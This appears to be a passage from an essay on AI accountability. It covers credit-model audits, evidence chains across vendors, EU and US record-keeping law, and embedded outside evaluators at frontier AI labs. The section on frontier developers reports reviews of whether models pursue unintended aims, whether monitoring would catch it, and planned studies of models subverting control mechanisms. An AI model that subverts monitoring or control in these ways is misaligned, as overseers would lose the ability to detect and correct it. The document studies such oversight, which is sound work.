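Secrecy helps only to a degree. In experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues with US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could often hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness that a company could hide fell towards zero in only one of the four tests, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Models make few mistakes on that easy task, so the extra errors from changed answers stand out. On harder tasks,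 a company can hide its changed answers among the model's ordinary errors.

Credit is likely to be a difficult case, because nobody can predict default very accurately, and for refused applicants there is no right answer to compare with. An auditor could instead ask real applicants for their decision letters and submit the applicants' details to the lender's system as queries. If the system approves many people whom the same version had refused, the lender has probably been giving the auditor special treatment. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assumed that the company can recognise every audit query, but queries that copy real applications are harder to recognise.

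### Access to weights and documents

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its weights. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the results of internal tests. The lender's three requirements need different levels:

| Access | R1 (smallest change) | R2a (no automatic refusals in outages) | R2b (defaults below 4%) |
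|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Can test a stated change, if the old version still answers | Can test only if an outage happens during the audit | No evidence on repayment |
| Weights | Can also confirm the version by its hash and run it independently | Little help, as R2a depends on the surrounding software | No evidence on repayment |
| Code, documents and records | Shows the inputs, cut-off and version used for each refusal | Can compare outages with refusals, and rehearse a failure | Shows the defaults, and how the lender counted them |

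For this lender, the weights matter mainly for R1, although public debate about access often concentrates on them. An auditor needs the repayment records for any check of R2b, and could complete that check without the model. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than query access, or should require certificates that a company's claims are true. For R2a and R2b, an auditor should ask for the records first.

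Wider access exposes trade secrets and applicants' personal data. To limit this exposure, the lender could let the auditor choose the records and run the calculations on its premises, and take away only the results. The auditor would then not have to trust the lender's totals, unlike the journalists in Amsterdam, who had to trust the city's.

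## From the record to the party that must answer

Suppose every check in the refused applicant's case has succeeded. The ombudsman's investigator has the log entry, an outside hash that matches it, a rerun that gives the same 31%, and the memorandum that set the cut-off. The applicant still has no loan or apology. For that to change, someone must have the right to see this evidence, the ability to judge it and the power to make the lender act.

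### What has to follow a finding

Bovens divides account-giving into three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum asks questions, and the forum passes judgement. If the actor faces no possible consequences, it is only volunteering information, though the forum doesn't have to impose consequences in every case. They may also come from another body, such as a parliament that presses an official to follow an ombudsman's recommendation. For a private lender, they could come from a financial regulator or a court.

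The process can fail at any stage. A newspaper may employ good statisticians but have no right to the lender's records. A regulator may have that right but no staff who can rerun a model. The lender's own auditors have access and probably the skill, but Verma and colleagues note that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders. If an internal auditor found that a tenth of the answers given under R1 were wrong, the applicant might never hear about it.

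Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits do not guarantee accountability, because they only produce information that others have to understand and use. A sound method matters partly because it leaves the audited company less room to dispute the findings. Suppose the investigator reported a ten-point gap in approval rates between two groups, based on 100 cases in each. With rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 points, so the lender could reasonably blame chance. If the same gap appeared with 4,800 cases in each group, the lender could not reasonably make that argument.

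In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues break accountability into questions: who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why, and how. For the refused loan, most of the answers are simple. The lender answers to the ombudsman for one refusal through a complaint, and the ombudsman judges the refusal against R1. The purpose is to let the applicant correct a mistake or apply again. But it is much harder to determine who is accountable when several organisations contribute to the decision.

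### Four parties to one refusal

In a variant of the invented example, the lender bought software from a vendor instead of training its own credit model. The software sends each application to a model that a third company runs. A loan officer at the lender confirms each refusal on a screen.

Suppose the credit bureau left the age of the applicant's oldest account blank, and the vendor's software replaced the blank with zero. The model therefore treated her as someone who had never borrowed and estimated her risk of default at 31%. With the true figure, the estimate would have been 22%, below the 25% cut-off.

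| Party | What it decided | What it recorded | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which past loans and inputs to train on | Model versions and tests; each request, for 30 days | The zero, but not that the software had filled it in |
| Software vendor | To replace blanks with zero | The values sent to the model, and the software version | The blank and the zero, but not the lender's decision |
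| Lender | To buy the software and set the cut-off at 25% | The bureau's reply, the estimate and the refusal | The blank, but not the zero |
| Loan officer | To confirm the refusal | A click and the time | An estimate of 31% and a red warning |

All four could defend themselves truthfully. The provider's model gave a sensible estimate for the inputs it received. The vendor's manual described the rule for blanks, and the lender could have changed the setting. The lender had bought a reputable product, and the officer did what the screen advised. The investigator can find the fault only by comparing the bureau's reply, which the lender has, with the values sent to the model, which only the vendor still has after 30 days.

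Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) describe this in *Decision Provenance* as a general problem of connected systems. An organisation usually loses sight of data once it crosses a technical or organisational boundary, which makes it hard to tell where something went wrong and who was responsible. They propose recording the whole chain of inputs to a decision and the effects that follow from it. In this example, a shared identifier like the one suggested for agents would connect the three companies' records.

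Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, that EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation has the legal duty. But the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. The lender here has to explain the refusal to the applicant, but its own records contain no reason for it beyond the number 31%.

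The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, each contribution may look too small to blame anyone for. It is more practical to make the lender answer to the applicant for the whole decision, and let it recover its losses from the suppliers, than to divide responsibility in proportion to each party's contribution. If responsibility were divided, she would need four separate investigations before she could complain to the right party. The lender also chose the suppliers and can negotiate terms with them, while she can't.

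This only works if the lender secures the right to the evidence before it needs it. The EU's AI Act helps somewhat, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the Act, the provider here would probably be the vendor, not the company that runs the model. The lender, as deployer, still has to negotiate its own contract. It should ask for the values sent to the model, the version of every component, notice of changes, and storage for as long as R1 lasts. A large supplier may refuse a small lender, which should then buy from someone else or promise its customers less.

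### Blaming the last human

An investigation that works back from the harm first reaches the person closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator of an automated system may take the blame and so protect the system and its makers, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

The prosecution after the Tempe crash shows how this can happen. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. She was at fault for watching a video, but it was Uber that had disabled the car's emergency braking, removed the second operator and designed software that did not expect pedestrians away from crossings. Uber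 did settle with members of Herzberg's family.

The invented loan officer has done less wrong but could still take the blame, because the lender's log records that a named person approved the refusal. An officer who confirms 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each one. The screen shows an estimate and a warning but not the blank field, so even a careful officer would have missed the mistake.

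Before blaming the officer, the investigator should find out whether the officer had enough time, information and authority to disagree. Some of this is in the records. If officers confirmed 4,998 of 5,000 refusals, typically in under ten seconds, their review was probably a formality. How the lender treated the two who disagreed would also help show whether officers were free to do so. Buscemi and colleagues include related checks in their list for the AI Act, such as whether people can supervise the system and take control from it. The lender could test this by occasionally showing officers an application with an obvious error, as it does with the refusal letters.

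The officer's click also creates a loophole in R1, which covers only automatic refusals. The lender could argue that a refusal is not automatic if a person confirmed it, and it would then owe nobody an explanation. The lender should extend R1 to every refusal in which an officer followed the system's advice.

### European duties to keep records and explain decisions

The AI Act places its main duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

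The six-month minimum would not have been enough for the refused applicant. If her lender had deleted the log entry in September 2024, it would have been gone for 18 months when she complained. The documentation would still exist, so an authority could learn how the model worked in general but not what it did with her application. A suitable retention period depends on when people are likely to need the entry, so the lender's five-year promise under R1 is a good reason to keep it longer.

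The provider must also monitor the system after its release, collecting and analysing performance data throughout its life. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination in lending could qualify, but one wrongly filled blank probably would not. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, so the provider's reporting depends on the deployer noticing incidents.

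Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer if a listed high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affected them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender might satisfy this by telling the applicant that a credit model estimated her risk and that card debt and a short credit history counted against her. Under R1, she would also learn how much less debt would have been enough for approval.

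The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems in use before these dates will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone will have to decide whether quarterly retraining counts as such a change. Companies that break these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the person who complained does not receive the money.

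Data protection law already gives loan applicants in the EU some rights, so they don't have to wait until 2027. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Lenders can therefore less easily avoid the law by having an officer sign off on the result, and the agency that calculated the score may have duties of its own.

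In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the court thought an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation is close to the one promised in R1. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides the matter.

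### When a company withholds evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from the software's manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is difficult if the manufacturer holds all the records.

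Under the directive, a claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

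Suppose an automatic braking system failed and a car injured a pedestrian. Under the presumption, a manufacturer that withheld the crash data, whether on purpose or after a careless search, could lose a case that it might have won with the data. The plaintiffs in the Benavides case had no such rule, and the judge refused to decide the case in their favour because of the missing data.

A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has, so the rule could benefit a manufacturer that records nothing. The directive's recitals partly close this gap by counting a failure to build in legally required logging as a breach of mandatory safety rules. Where no law requires a log, a claimant may still succeed by showing that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and that a defect is likely.

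The directive does not help the refused applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A wrongly refused applicant who wants compensation therefore has to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or the ordinary law of the country where she lives.

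### Records of automated decisions in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on records of automated decisions, so the duties depend on the sector and the state. For consumer credit, Regulation B requires lenders to keep an application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. If the invented lender had been American, it would still have had to hold the application when the complaint arrived in March 2026, about a month before the 25 months ended.

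Applicants refused credit in the United States also have a right to know the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just tell them that they failed to reach the required score. But the regulation doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the version of the model that produced the score. An investigator could therefore obtain the inputs and the stated reasons and still be unable to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

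California has stricter rules for employers. Since October 2025 they have had to keep personnel records for four years, including the data that automated decision systems use or produce.

| Rule | Who keeps what | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | The provider keeps the design, tests and instructions | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, logs | Providers and deployers keep the automatic logs they control | 6 months |
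| US Regulation B | The lender keeps the application and the information used to evaluate it | 25 months after notice of the decision |
| California employment rules | The employer keeps personnel records and data from automated systems | 4 years |

The AI Act requires more information about how a system was built to be kept, while Regulation B requires lenders to keep individual applications for longer. An investigator who wants to rerun a refused application needs both kinds of record. A lender that operates in both the EU and the US could keep each application and the model version that assessed it for the longest period that any of its duties or promises requires, if data protection law allows it.

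### Outside review at frontier developers

Companies that build the most capable AI models hold almost all the evidence about those models' risks. Outside review has begun mostly through voluntary agreements. Bovens allows the obligation to give an account to be self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But a company that agrees to review voluntarily may also be able to change the terms.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting on aims that nobody intended. The three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This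 is a weak basis for confidence about later models, because capabilities keep growing.

The reviewers also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version were therefore likely to get too favourable a view.

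The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of their text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its review.

METR has since gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic granted this access because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

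Anthropic had the power to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

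A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If evaluators with this much access can't settle whether a company has crossed a threshold, the evidence may be ambiguous or the threshold may be too vague. A numerical threshold, such as a lender's 4% limit on defaults, avoids this problem.

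Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone else could clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An embedded evaluator can usefully look for trouble and report it, but without a checkable claim the result is an expert opinion, not verification in the strict sense.

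OpenAI began a similar programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. That is enough time to assess the current tests, but not to see how OpenAI uses them over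 several releases.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but plausibly meets the company's commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Outsiders could compare the pilot with the promise only because the promise and the pilot's terms were both public.

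Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

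Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its three reviews. The reviews criticise Anthropic's methods and dispute one of its judgements, which is some evidence that the evaluators can disagree with the company. The reviews do not answer the point about authority. Anthropic's chief executive had compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a regulator that can issue orders. METR can only inform people who may have such powers, and Anthropic's redactions limit what those people learn.

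### Do record duties only produce paperwork?

Duties to keep and publish records may lead companies to produce documents nobody uses. The best-known example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers may use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

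The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 can keep using the tool unchanged and still comply with that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

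Few employers appear to have published even that much. In 2024, Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators had searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it didn't apply, or used no such tool.

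The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. That isn't surprising, because a candidate who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved.

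This is strong evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when companies decide whether it applies to them and the regulator waits for complaints, but much weaker evidence against keeping records. The comptroller's auditors found the potential breaches by searching the same kind of material that the agency had. Similarly, public logs had an effect in the Symantec certificate case because Google searched them and could refuse to trust the issuer.

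Buscemi and colleagues distinguish controls, such as procedures and documentation, from tests of how a system behaves. A regulator that checks only controls encourages companies to write good documents, so it should also test a sample of decisions. Each year, the ombudsman could choose 20 past refusals at random and ask the invented lender to explain them under R1. If the lender could not explain 10% of its refusals, it would have an 88% chance of failing on at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The check would take a few days of work a year, and the lender would not know in advance which 20 records it would need.
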